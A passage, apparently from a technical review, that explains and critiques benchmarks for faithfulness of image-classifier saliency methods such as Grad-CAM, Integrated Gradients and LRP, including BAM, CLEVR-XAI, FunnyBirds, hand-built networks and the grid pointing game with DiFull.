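If the four cells average 0.20 with the dog and 0.40 with the bamboo, the method passes on this pair. A method that passes on 80 of 100 pairs has a rate of 80%, and chance is about 50%. Each failure is a false positive, meaning the heatmap assigns more importance to an irrelevant object than to the scenery it replaced.

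The input independence rate tests the opposite behaviour: a heatmap should stay the same when a change to the picture makes no difference to the model. An ordinary pasted dog might shift the output a little, so Yang and Kim compute a special patch δ for each image by minimising

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² − η‖δ‖² + R

The first term keeps the classifier's outputs close to their original values. The second, with a small weight η, rewards a large change to the pixels, because otherwise the best solution would be to add no patch. R keeps the colours within the valid range and discourages changes outside the dog's outline. The search starts from a picture of a dog, and a person can still recognise the dog in the result. In one of their examples, the dog is plainly visible although the first term is only 0.2.

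input independence rate = share of images in which |g(f, x + δ) − g(f, x)| / g(f, x) < t

Yang and Kim set the threshold t to 10% because they judged by eye that larger changes are noticeable in most methods' heatmaps. If the region average is 0.40 without the patch, a method passes if the average with the patch is 0.43 (a 7.5% change) and fails if it is 0.46 (a 15% change). The classifier for this test was trained on scenes with no pasted objects, according to PyPI. Making the patch requires only access to gradients, so the test could run on ordinary classifiers too.

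### Grad-CAM, gradients and TCAV

Yang and Kim tested Grad-CAM, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and the gradient multiplied by the input. They also tested TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which doesn't produce heatmaps. TCAV takes example pictures of a concept, such as dogs, and finds the direction in the network's internal activations that separates them from other pictures. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which a small step in that direction raises the network's score for that class.

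Over 10,000 images, TCAV and Grad-CAM had the highest model contrast scores, and changing the size and position of the objects made little difference. In the graded series, TCAV's contrast followed the drop in accuracy most closely, and Grad-CAM's was second. The other methods' values changed far less from one classifier to the next. With Guided Backpropagation, the edges of the dog stayed visible whether or not the dog mattered to the classification.

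Grad-CAM and the plain gradient scored highest on input dependence. The gradient takes the least computation of these methods, and several of the others compute it as a first step, so their extra computation did not improve their results on this test. Grad-CAM and the gradient were also the exceptions on input independence. Most of the other methods changed the importance they assigned to the dog region in over 80% of the images, although the patch had hardly affected the classifier. Each of these two tests used only 100 images, so a measured rate of 80% is uncertain by about eight points either way, and small gaps between methods mean little.

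The plain gradient does well on both tests that change the picture but badly on the one that changes the model. Yang and Kim conclude that the best method depends on which mistake a user most needs to avoid.

A later paper that Kim co-wrote qualifies TCAV's lead. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) point out that higher is not always better for TCAV. If a concept is irrelevant, a step in its direction should raise the class score about as often as it lowers it, which gives a TCAV score of 0.5. A perfect result is therefore 1 for the object classifier and 0.5 for the scene classifier, a contrast of 0.5. When they repeated the calculation with resampled example pictures on BAM and on a simpler set of coloured bars, the scores for irrelevant concepts were mostly close to 0 or 1. The contrast is then near 1 or near 0, and a contrast near 1 looks better than the perfect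 0.5.

The experiment with bars also shows why this happens. Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones regardless of colour, and it made no errors on the test images. Its activations still encoded colour, and TCAV rated colour as significant in two of three layers. TCAV counts only the sign of each effect, so a tiny but consistent effect gets the same score as a large one. Measuring the size of the effect instead brought the scores for irrelevant concepts close to zero. Similarly, BAM's scene classifier may well encode the dog in its activations without using it to name the scene.

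### What an edge detector would score

A simple way to test the benchmark itself is to score an edge detector, a filter that marks every place where brightness changes abruptly. Its output resembles some of the sharper heatmaps, but it cannot explain the classifier's decisions because it does not use the classifier.

An edge detector's model contrast score is exactly zero when the scores for both classifiers are averaged over the same images. The filter draws the same edges for both, so the region averages cancel, however conspicuous the dog is. The filter could still do well on a score based only on agreement with the dog's outline. Schrouff and colleagues average over the images that each model classified correctly, and these two sets differ slightly, so an edge detector could score a little above or below zero.

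There is no such guarantee for the input dependence rate. Bamboo is full of edges, and pasting a smooth-coated dog over it may reduce their number. The filter would then give the region a lower value with the dog than without it, and pass. Over a plain wall, the same dog would make the filter fail. The filter's overall rate depends on which objects cover which backgrounds, and could exceed 50%.

An edge detector will usually fail the input independence test, since a visible dog adds new edges, but other useless heatmaps pass easily. A fixed bright spot in the middle of the picture scores 100% because it never changes. Random noise scores nearly as high. If a region contains 5,000 pixels and each gets a random value between 0 and 1, the average stays within about 1% of 0.5 most of the time, far inside the 10% limit. The fixed spot scores zero on the other two measures, and noise scores at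 chance. A high input independence rate is therefore informative only for a method that has also shown a clear contrast between models.

A contrast above zero shows that the heatmap depends on the model, but the heatmap can still consist mostly of edges. This is probably true of Guided Backpropagation, given how little its heatmap of the dog changed across the graded series.

### Scale and sign

Before scoring, Yang and Kim cap each heatmap's extreme values at the 99th percentile, rescale the heatmap to run from 0 to 1 and use only the positive values. Region averages are still not comparable across methods after this rescaling. A smooth, coarse heatmap can have values near 1 across the whole dog. In a speckled heatmap, a few pixels reach 1 and the rest of the dog stays close to 0, so the average is small for both classifiers and the difference between them must also be small.

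Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, measured how much this matters. They built a larger version of the benchmark with 53 types of object and 100 types of scene, using about 2.6 million images for training and 379,000 for evaluation. Many objects cut out of COCO were unrecognisable, so they kept only those that an object detector could still identify. They also discarded scenes in which the detector already found an object. The table gives their region averages for ResNet-50, with the ratio of the two averages added. The last column is the mass score for the object classifier minus that for the scene classifier.

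| Method | Object classifier | Scene classifier | Model contrast | Ratio | Contrast in mass score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.754 | 0.261 | 0.492 | 2.9 | 0.205 |
| Excitation Backprop, contrastive | 0.293 | 0.025 | 0.268 | 11.7 | 0.653 |
| Gradient | 0.090 | 0.019 | 0.071 | 4.7 | 0.310 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.076 | 0.029 | 0.046 | 2.6 | 0.285 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.024 | 1.9 | 0.301 |

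Grad-CAM has by far the largest contrast, seven times that of the gradient. But when the object stops mattering, the gradient's average for the object falls by a factor of 4.7 and Grad-CAM's by only 2.9. Li and colleagues therefore consider Grad-CAM's advantage unfair and introduced the version based on mass scores, in which Grad-CAM comes last. That version is also biased, because it penalises a 7 by 7 grid for spilling over the object's edges. On the network VGG16, where Grad-CAM works with a 14 by 14 grid, it came second of five with 0.693. Grad-CAM's first place in the original benchmark, which also used ResNet-50, is therefore partly due to how the score treats coarse heatmaps, though its close match with the accuracy drops in the graded series is harder to explain by scale alone.

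Rescaling each heatmap separately can also affect the tests that change the picture. For example, the dog region might average 2 before rescaling, with or without the dog, while the highest value elsewhere in the heatmap drops from 10 to 8 when the dog appears. Dividing by the maximum then raises the region's average from 0.20 to 0.25, so the method fails on both input dependence and input independence because of a change outside the region.

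Discarding the negative values causes a different problem on input independence. Suppose a model subtracts one pixel from another, f = x₁ − x₂, and an image has the values 2 and 1. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives the pixels +2 and −1, which add up to the output, 1. If a patch raises both pixels by 3, the output is still 1, but the heatmap values become +5 and −4. The region average stays at 0.5 if the signs are kept, but rises from 1 to 2.5 if negative values count as zero. The method then fails, even though it described the model correctly on both images. The plain gradient passes because it is +1 and −1 on both images.

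Because of the high failure rates, Yang and Kim question the common practice of multiplying heatmaps by the image. Their patches are built to leave the output unchanged, but in real networks this may happen because positive and negative effects cancel, as in this example. Some of the heatmaps counted as failures could therefore be showing those effects accurately. The number is unknown because real networks aren't linear and the published rates don't separate the two explanations.

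### False positives and easy tests

Yang and Kim deliberately limited the benchmark to false positives, meaning features that a heatmap presents as important when they aren't. They regard false positives as the more dangerous error to leave undetected, because a person who sees a dog highlighted will believe that the model used the dog. The model contrast score penalises one kind of omission, since a method that misses the dog when explaining the object classifier gets a low contrast. But the benchmark doesn't check the rest of the picture. If a method correctly gave the dog a low value for the scene classifier but highlighted the sky when the classifier had used the bamboo, all three scores would stay the same. Yang and Kim leave tests for such omissions to others.

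The input dependence rate is also blind to the size of an error. Li and colleagues found that contrastive Excitation Backprop, which led their mass-score comparison on both networks, was the worst of five methods on input dependence. It gave the irrelevant object a higher value than the scenery behind it in 20% of images on ResNet-50 and in 28% on VGG16. But its average value for such objects was only 0.025 on ResNet-50. When both values in a pair are close to zero, a trivial difference decides whether the method passes. (Li and colleagues report these failures themselves under the name "input dependence rate", so in their paper a low rate is good, while in Yang and Kim's a high one is.)

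Pasted objects look artificial, but Yang and Kim argue that the task is easy, so a method that fails it will probably fail on harder cases too. They do not claim that a method which passes can be trusted elsewhere. Their argument is convincing for gross failures, such as a heatmap that outlines the dog for every classifier. It is less convincing for moderate failures, because a cut-out dog has a hard border that a photographed dog lacks, and a method sensitive to edges may do worse here than on natural pictures.

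The benchmark is even weaker as a guide to choosing between methods. The plain gradient did best on input dependence in both versions. Grad-CAM roughly matched the gradient in the original, but in the version with more objects and scenes it ranked second of five methods on one network and fourth on the other. Li and colleagues also saw rankings change when they trained the same type of network with different settings, and they doubt that a ranking from either version would hold on other data.

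Other researchers have used the benchmark's images without its scores. *Self-Interpretable Model with TransformationEquivariant Interpretation* (2021) trains a model once on the object labels and once on the scene labels, and compares example heatmaps with those of other methods, including Grad-CAM. Readers have to judge these heatmaps by eye, which Yang and Kim had wanted to replace. In their example image, most methods' heatmaps shifted away from the dog for the scene classifier, and they found it hard to rank the methods by looking.

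## Rendered scenes: CLEVR-XAI and FunnyBirds

A dog cut out of one photograph and pasted into another has a hard border and the wrong lighting. Rendering the whole scene with 3D software avoids this and also records which object each pixel belongs to. The CLEVR-XAI and FunnyBirds benchmarks both take their references from such scenes. CLEVR-XAI derives the reference from a question about the scene, while in FunnyBirds the experimenters remove parts of a bird and measure how the model's output changes.

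### Questions about coloured shapes

*Towards Ground Truth Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Osman, Arras and Samek, 2020) builds on CLEVR, an existing program that generates pictures of spheres, cubes and cylinders on a plain grey surface. Each object is large or small, metal or rubber, and one of eight colours. The model receives a picture and a question in English and picks one of 28 answers.

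The generator writes every question as a short program, which yields the reference region. For the question "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the program keeps the small objects, then the cyan ones among them, then the spheres. It checks that exactly one object is left and reads off its material. That object is the reference region. The dataset has 39,761 simple questions of this kind for 10,000 pictures with three to ten objects each. It also includes a looser mask that covers all the objects in the picture. Any value outside this mask lies on the grey surface, which contains no information about the answer.

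A revised version of the benchmark, named CLEVR-XAI, adds 100,000 complex questions, for which it is less obvious which objects the mask should include. Suppose a picture shows seven objects and the question is "Is the cyan sphere the same size as the metal cube?" One branch of the program selects the two cyan objects and then the sphere among them, while the other selects the two metal objects and then the cube. The strictest mask contains only the sphere and the cube. A wider one contains all four objects selected at any step, and the widest contains all seven. A fourth mask adds the program's last non-empty selection to the strictest one, because some questions never single out one object. Over the whole dataset, the strictest mask contains 2.0 objects on average, the mask of all selected objects 4.8 and the mask of all objects 6.5.

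The model is a Relation Network, which processes the image with four convolutional layers and then compares pairs of positions, taking the question into account. It answers 98.2% of the simple questions and 93.3% of the complex ones correctly. Osman and colleagues score heatmaps only for correct answers, and they exclude complex questions that involve counting, on which the model is less accurate.

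### Relevance rank accuracy and colour channels

One of their two scores is the mass score. The other, relevance rank accuracy, looks at which pixels have the highest values. If the reference region has K pixels, one takes the K highest-valued pixels of the heatmap and counts how many are inside:

rank accuracy = (number of the K highest-valued pixels that lie in the region) / K

If a region has 400 pixels and 300 of the heatmap's 400 highest values fall inside it, the heatmap scores 0.75. The score resembles a pointing game with 400 points instead of one. A few extreme values can dominate the mass score but not this one. The average target object in the simple questions covers 428 of the picture's 16,384 pixels, so the chance level for both scores is about 0.03.

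Many attribution methods give each pixel three values, one each for red, green and blue, while the mask has one value per pixel. Comparing the two requires merging the three values, and the literature has no standard way to do this. In a small example heatmap, the object covers two pixels, with channel values (6, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2). One background pixel has values (3, −3, 0), and ten others have (1, 0, 0) each.

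| Merging rule | Object pixels | Strong background pixel | Ten faint pixels | Mass score | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6 and 6 | 0 | 1 each | 12/22 = 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Largest absolute value | 6 and 2 | 3 | 1 each | 8/21 = 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Sum of squares | 36 and 12 | 18 | 1 each | 48/76 = 0.63 | 0.50 |

Summing lets positive and negative values cancel, so the strong background pixel vanishes. Squaring increases high values relative to low ones, so the faint background contributes almost nothing and the mass score usually rises.

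The merging rule affects real heatmaps just as much. In the 2020 experiments, which covered three methods and six merging rules, Integrated Gradients had a mass score of 0.68 with the sum of squares and 0.39 with the largest absolute value. LRP's score fell from 0.80 to 0.56. The rule can also change which method scores higher. With the mask of all objects, Integrated Gradients scored 0.97 and LRP 0.90 under the sum of squares, but LRP scored higher under each of the other five rules.

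### Ten methods on CLEVR-XAI

For the larger comparison, Osman and colleagues tuned every method on the simple questions, choosing the settings and merging rule that gave the highest score. The table below reports those scores, so it shows each method at its best. It has eleven rows for ten methods because Excitation Backprop is LRP with one particular setting. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM heatmap by one from Guided Backpropagation. Large objects have more than 1,000 pixels.

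| Method | Mass score | Rank accuracy | Mass score, large objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
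| Deconvolution | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

The tuning matters a great deal. Integrated Gradients scores 0.71 with a grey baseline that matches the average colour of the pictures, but 0.27 with the usual black baseline, far below the plain gradient. SmoothGrad would lose at least 0.10 with the settings its inventors recommended. Someone who explains ordinary photographs has no masks to tune against, so their results may be much closer to the untuned ones.

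Low resolution is a major reason Grad-CAM ranks last. The last convolutional grid in this network is 7 by 7, so each cell covers about 330 pixels, while the average small object covers 189. On large objects, Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rises from 0.17 to 0.55, level with the plain gradient. Osman and colleagues instead attribute the ranking to Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradient over the whole grid, which dilutes information about position, and this may also contribute.

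The choice of mask also changes the gaps between methods. On the complex questions, LRP scores 0.82 and Integrated Gradients 0.67 with the strictest mask. The gap narrows with the mask of all selected objects, where LRP scores 0.91 and Integrated Gradients 0.87. With the mask of all objects, Integrated Gradients scores higher, at 0.97 against 0.96. Much of what counts as error under the strictest mask therefore lies on objects the model may have needed to find the answer.

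### Conflicts with earlier comparisons

These results contradict several earlier ones. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heatmaps change when a network's weights are randomised. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed that test, while the gradient and Grad-CAM passed. On CLEVR-XAI, the two methods that failed do better than the two that passed. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues removed pixels, retrained, and found that Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation were no better than random. Yang and Kim's benchmark also favoured Grad-CAM over Guided Backpropagation.

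Osman and colleagues criticize tests that alter the model or the images, because these move away from the prediction that the heatmap is supposed to explain. Their own test, CLEVR-XAI, has the advantage of leaving both as they were in training. But the tests also measure different things. Adebayo's test measures whether a heatmap depends on the model's weights, while CLEVR-XAI measures whether it falls on the object in question. A method could therefore do well on one and badly on the other without either result being wrong.

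The scores show that Guided Backpropagation does more than trace edges. It puts 0.72 of its value on objects of any kind. The target makes up about a sixth of the objects' total area, so a filter that traced all objects equally would put only around 0.12 on the target. Guided Backpropagation puts 0.58 there, so its heatmap depends on the question.

### Did the model use the right object?

The CLEVR-XAI scores measure faithfulness only if a model that answers correctly has used the objects in the mask. A model that answers wrongly may have used other objects. When asked for the colour of a yellow rubber ball, for example, the model answered "brown". None of the heatmaps put any measurable value on the ball, and the researchers conclude that the model had used a small brown cylinder instead. A perfectly faithful heatmap would also have scored zero, so they exclude wrong answers.

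A correct answer can also come from the wrong object. There are only two materials, so a model that relies on the wrong object will still give the right answer about half the time. The model's accuracy is 98.2%, so such lucky answers must be rare, and it could hardly do so well without using the target. But it may also use other parts of the image. For example, a shadow can reveal an object's shape, but the masks leave shadows out. The strip of background around an object may help in the same way.

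To check this, Osman and colleagues repeated the comparison with questions about colour, which the model can answer only from the object itself. LRP's mass score rose from 0.85 to 0.87, and that of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.71 to 0.70. They take these small differences as evidence that the model relies on the target for every kind of question. But this check relies on the same heatmaps the benchmark is meant to judge. A method that highlighted whatever object was named in the question would give equally stable scores even if the model used shadows. A more direct test would be to render the same picture again without the shadow or without a neighbouring object.

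### Birds made of five parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, run that kind of test. They used a 3D program to design 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings. The parts can form 2,592 birds, and they picked 50 at random as classes. They rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects.

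To measure how important a bird's beak is, FunnyBirds renders the same bird without it and records how far the score for its class falls. The renderer draws what was behind the beak, so the picture has no hole or grey patch. The network was also trained on birds with missing parts. In half of the training images, the researchers removed a random number of parts and counted every class that matched the remaining parts as correct. This addresses the main objection to deletion tests, that the altered images resemble nothing in the training data.

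A part's value is the sum of the heatmap's pixel values inside the part's outline, widened slightly to include the edges. A part counts as highlighted if its sum exceeds a certain percentage of the heatmap's total. Hesse and colleagues use these sums and the list of highlighted parts to compute three main scores, each ranging from 0 to 1.

*Correctness* compares the heatmap's ranking of the parts with their ranking by how much removing each one lowers the class score. Suppose that removing the beak lowers the class score most, followed by the wings, feet, eyes and tail, and that the heatmap gives the same order except that the wings come before the beak. The rank correlation ρ is then 0.9, and the correctness score, (1 + ρ)/2, is 0.95. A heatmap unrelated to the model gets about 0.5.

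*Completeness* measures whether the highlighted parts account for the decision. It combines four checks:

- Do the highlighted parts include a set that is enough to identify the class?
- Does the prediction stay the same if only the highlighted parts remain?
- Does it change if the highlighted parts are gone?
- Does the heatmap leave out parts and background objects whose removal lowers the score by less than 5%?

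The completeness score gives equal weight to the average of the first three and to the fourth. Without the fourth, a heatmap that highlighted the whole bird would score very well. The researchers set the percentage for highlighting at the value that best balances the two parts.

*Contrastivity* tests whether the heatmap changes with the class being explained. For each bird, the researchers pick two other classes that each share two parts with it, with no part in both pairs. One might share its beak and tail, the other its wings and feet. The heatmap for the first class should give the beak and tail a higher total than the heatmap for the second class, and the reverse should hold for the wings and feet. Chance performance is 0.5. The test counts only images on which the model itself treats these parts differently for the two classes.

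### Results on FunnyBirds

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and methods, eleven of which are in the table. "Chefer's LRP" is a version of LRP for transformers. The BagNet network scores small patches of the image separately and combines the results, so its patch scores serve as a heatmap.

| Network | Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
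| VGG16 | Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| VGG16 | Integrated Gradients | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| VGG16 | RISE | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-50 | RISE | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| ViT-B/16 | Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| ViT-B/16 | Integrated Gradients | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
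| ViT-B/16 | RISE | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| ViT-B/16 | Chefer's LRP | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| BagNet | patch scores | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Correctness is the weak point of nearly every method. On ResNet-50, the methods that assign graded importance get correctness scores between 0.53 and 0.59, barely above the 0.5 that an unrelated heatmap would get. They usually find the parts that matter, but their scores give almost no reliable information about which parts matter more. The best result in the study is 0.79, for RISE on the transformer, which corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.58.

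Part of the shortfall may come from the reference. BagNet's heatmap closely matches the network's actual computation, yet it scores only 0.76. Removing a wing compares the wing with whatever was behind it, while BagNet's heatmap shows how much the patches containing the wing contributed. Both are reasonable definitions of importance, but they can rank the parts differently.

Grad-CAM ranks last on CLEVR-XAI. On FunnyBirds, it has the highest mean score of the six methods on VGG16 and ranks third on ResNet-50, but on the transformer its heatmaps distinguish between classes no better than chance. Hesse and colleagues suspect that coarse methods do worse because the birds' parts are small, which is consistent with Grad-CAM ranking higher on VGG16, where its grid is finer. Discarding the signs of Integrated Gradients values, a common practice, raised completeness slightly but lowered contrastivity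 from 0.98 to 0.86 on ResNet-50 and from 0.91 to 0.74 on the transformer, apparently because the negative values show which parts are evidence against a class.

LIME's overall mean is about 0.30 on all three networks, although its completeness is between 0.86 and 0.91, because the results table enters zeros for its correctness and contrastivity. These two scores are undefined for LIME because the researchers treat it as a method that only marks regions as important or unimportant. Small differences in the mean are also uncertain. When the researchers retrained the networks, the mean for the two methods they checked changed by up to 0.023 on the convolutional networks and 0.039 on the transformer. They doubt that a single number can rank explanation methods.

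Researchers still use FunnyBirds to support claims that new methods are faithful. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) evaluates its method on the benchmark and with tests that alter pixels. The method builds heatmaps from named features such as "yellow beak". FunnyBirds defines its classes by such features, so it suits the method unusually well, and success there is weaker evidence that the method is faithful for classes without clear parts.

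### Assumed reliance and measured reliance

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues reviewed sixteen benchmarks and put CLEVR-XAI in the largest group, where researchers train a model on a task and use the element that determines the answer as the reference. That reference stays the same whatever the model has learnt. FunnyBirds is the only one of the sixteen that derives its reference from interventions on the trained model. If a FunnyBirds network ignored tails, removing the tail would not change the network's score, and a heatmap that gave the tail no importance would get credit.

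However, FunnyBirds measures the importance of one part at a time. If a network can recognise a class from either its beak or its tail, removing just one changes little because the other is still there. Both parts then get an importance near zero, although the network uses both and would fail if both were removed. A heatmap that correctly highlights them loses points. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the correctness score assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately, which real networks may not do.

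Such redundancy is probably common in FunnyBirds. The 50 classes use only a small share of the 2,592 possible birds, so a few parts are often enough to identify a class, and training on incomplete birds teaches the network to classify birds with parts missing. Several parts may then have almost no measured effect, making the order among them close to random. The rank correlation still gives that order as much weight as the order of the parts that matter, which could explain some of the low correctness scores. The completeness checks are less affected because they remove several parts together, but they test only the combination selected using the heatmap.

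CLEVR-XAI avoids this redundancy problem because the answer usually depends on one object. Its questions also test whether a method picks the right object out of up to ten. A benchmark could combine the two approaches by re-rendering each CLEVR scene with one object removed at a time. For a question about the cyan sphere, this would show directly whether the metal cube next to it influenced the model's answer.

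### Classifiers with known evidence

Another solution is to build the classifier by hand, so that nobody has to infer what it uses. In 2021, Guidotti published seneca-img, a generator of such classifiers. As Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe it, the images are grids of cells on a black background, and half of them contain a certain pattern. The classifier is a simple rule that searches only for this pattern, so the pattern is the correct explanation of its decision. Because the rule is not a neural network, it can test methods such as LIME but not those that need a network's internals.

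Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, therefore built an actual convolutional network and set all its weights themselves. Its first layer detects small patterns of 3 by 3 pixels. Later layers combine the detections with logical operations, using units whose output cannot go below 0 or above 1:

- "A and B" adds the two inputs and subtracts 1, so the result is 1 only if both are present.
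- "A or B" adds the two inputs, and the upper limit keeps the result at 1 if both are present.
- "Not A" is 1 minus the input.

A class might require one combination of patterns in a certain cell, or the absence of another. The network makes no errors on its test images. The researchers get the reference by tracing the class score back to the pixels. An "and" passes its full influence to both inputs, while an "or" divides it among the inputs that are present. Negative contributions stay negative, so the researchers can check separately how well a method finds the pixels that count for a class and those that count against it.

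Brandt and colleagues argue that setting weights is easier than designing training data that forces a network to learn exactly one rule. They are right that it removes any doubt about what the network computes, but it leaves open how to divide the credit between inputs. Passing full influence to both inputs of an "and" is a convention, and giving each input half would be equally consistent with the network. Sundararajan and colleagues met the same ambiguity with the function min(x₁, x₂). Brandt and colleagues also multiply positive contributions by the pixel values, which favours methods that do the same. They acknowledge that their reference may differ from what a given method is designed to show.

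Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad both had a precision of 0.70 for pixels that count in favour of the class, meaning the share of the highlighting that was correct. For pixels that count against it, precision fell to 0.44 and 0.47. A later version of the benchmark adds a hand-built transformer. In this version, presented in August 2026, Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027), in *BEAM*, again found negative contributions and positive ones explained unequally well. They report three more failures:

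- If a pattern appears several times and only some copies affect the output, the methods highlight all of them.
- The methods explain non-linear relationships between input and output incorrectly.
- They do not show that an image belongs to a class because something is missing.

Guidotti has since returned to trained classifiers. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) criticise his earlier generator for excluding methods that use a model's internals. Their framework, published in September, instead removes parts as FunnyBirds does, and extends this approach to time series and tables. For images, they turned the birds into white silhouettes on a black background. Without colour, three classes were indistinguishable from others, which left 47 classes.

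Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compared heatmaps from six methods with the measured importance of the bird's parts, and the ranking depended on the score. LIME came last on similarity, which adds up the overlap between the heatmap and the reference after scaling (0.29, against 0.38 for Integrated Gradients). LIME came first, with 0.93, on a score for separating important pixels from randomly drawn ones, while Integrated Gradients got 0.51, about the same as a random heatmap. They explain that LIME's patches separate the white bird from the black background but distribute importance badly among the bird's parts.

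### From built models to trained ones

A hand-built network differs from a trained one in ways that affect heatmaps. Its "or" unit, for example, levels off when both inputs are 1, so the gradient there is zero. Common trained networks have no such upper limit, though they can level off in other ways, so a gradient method's failure on the hand-built network may exaggerate how often it fails elsewhere. A method that works on a few clean logical steps also may not work on a trained network, which spreads its evidence over thousands of units with small, overlapping effects.

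The realism of the images seems to matter less than the choice of network. When Hesse and colleagues added real photographs as backgrounds and textured parts to FunnyBirds, their results hardly changed, because the networks learnt to ignore the additions. On identical images, however, Grad-CAM's mean score fell from 0.86 with VGG16 to 0.69 with ResNet-50. If a ranking changes from one trained network to another, there is little reason to expect a ranking from a hand-built network to hold for either.

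Some individual failures are more likely than rankings to carry over to trained networks. When a class depends on the absence of a stripe, an ordinary heatmap has no obvious pixels to highlight. This limitation comes from the form of the explanation, so training the network differently would not remove it. It is less clear whether the tendency to highlight every copy of a pattern would carry over. In a hand-built network, all copies pass through the same detector. Whether a trained network keeps them apart has to be tested on that network, for instance by removing one copy at a time.

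## Image grids and classifiers that cannot see the whole image

Grid tests start from ordinary trained classifiers and photographs, unlike tests on hand-built networks. The experimenter joins several photographs of different classes into one picture, generates a heatmap for one class and measures how much of it falls on the photograph of that class.

### The grid pointing game

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021) introduced this test in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* to evaluate a network they had designed to produce its own heatmaps. They tiled nine photographs, each of a different class, in a three-by-three grid. The test is now called the grid pointing game, although it ignores the heatmap's peak and uses the mass score of the positive values, with the whole tile of the class as the reference region.

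Suppose a two-by-two grid shows a dog, a cat, a car and a boat, and the positive values in the heatmap for "dog" add up to 12 on the dog tile, 4 on the cat, 3 on the car and 1 on the boat. The score is the dog tile's share of the total, 12/20 = 0.60. A heatmap that spread its value evenly would score 0.25, or 0.11 on a three-by-three grid.

The test needs no outlines, because the photographs' class labels determine which tile is the right one. It also avoids the problem of the train and its tracks, since both are in the same tile and a heatmap gets full credit for highlighting either. However, the score doesn't depend on where in the tile the highlighting falls, so a heatmap that highlighted only the sky above the train would also score 1.

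The reference is sound only if the other tiles contain no evidence for the class. Böhle and colleagues therefore used the photographs that the network classified most confidently, and later researchers required a confidence of at least 99%. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because confidence depends on the gap between class scores. If a photograph of a husky scores 20 for "husky" and 15 for "wolf", the network's confidence in "husky" is more than 99%, even though the photograph also contains a lot of evidence for "wolf".

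In many networks, the last step averages the evidence over all positions, so a grid's score for a class is roughly the average of what its tiles would score alone. If a wolf tile scores 20 for "wolf", the husky tile 15 and the other two 0, the grid scores 8.75. A heatmap that divided this score faithfully would put only 20/35 = 0.57 of its value on the wolf tile, and it would lose points for the share it put on the husky tile.

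### Cutting the connections between tiles

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, removed this ambiguity by changing the classifier. In their test, DiFull, each tile passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own copy of the classification head, the final layers that turn the network's features into class scores. The score for the top-left photograph therefore cannot depend on any pixel in the other three, and any importance a heatmap assigns to those pixels is certainly wrong.

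Some grids also have two photographs of the same class, in the top-left and bottom-right corners. If both show dogs, a method that only detects dogs will highlight both, although only one of them can affect the score being explained. A method that highlights them equally gets 0.5.

Grad-CAM had this problem because it averages the gradient into one weight per pattern and applies that weight at every position. If floppy ears raise the score for the top-left dog, the pattern gets a positive weight, and Grad-CAM also highlights the ears of the bottom-right dog. LayerCAM, which skips the averaging, scored almost perfectly. RISE did badly because it attributes the change in the output equally to all the pixels it hides together, including the irrelevant ones.

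The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and the gradient multiplied by the input all had nearly perfect scores. This was almost guaranteed, because these methods compute their values from gradients, and the gradient is zero for any pixel in a disconnected tile, since changing that pixel doesn't change the output. Occlusion also passes, because covering a disconnected tile has no effect on the output. Guided Backpropagation passes even though, in Yang and Kim's benchmark, it kept drawing the edges of dogs that the classifier did not need.

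Failing DiFull therefore proves that a method can highlight pixels that have no influence on the output. Passing it does not show that the values inside the right tile are correct, and Rao and colleagues call passing a necessary but not a sufficient condition. A failure also needs careful interpretation, because Grad-CAM's averaging loses nothing in an ordinary ResNet, where the final layer's gradient is the same at every position. The error appears when a pattern affects the network's output in one place but not in another. DiFull forces this, but it could also happen in a classifier that has learnt to rely on a fixed part of the image.

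DiPart is a milder version of DiFull. The convolutional layers process the whole grid at once, as usual, and only the heads are separate, so pixels just across a tile's border can have some influence. The results were very similar to DiFull's, apart from a narrow strip of highlighting along the borders.

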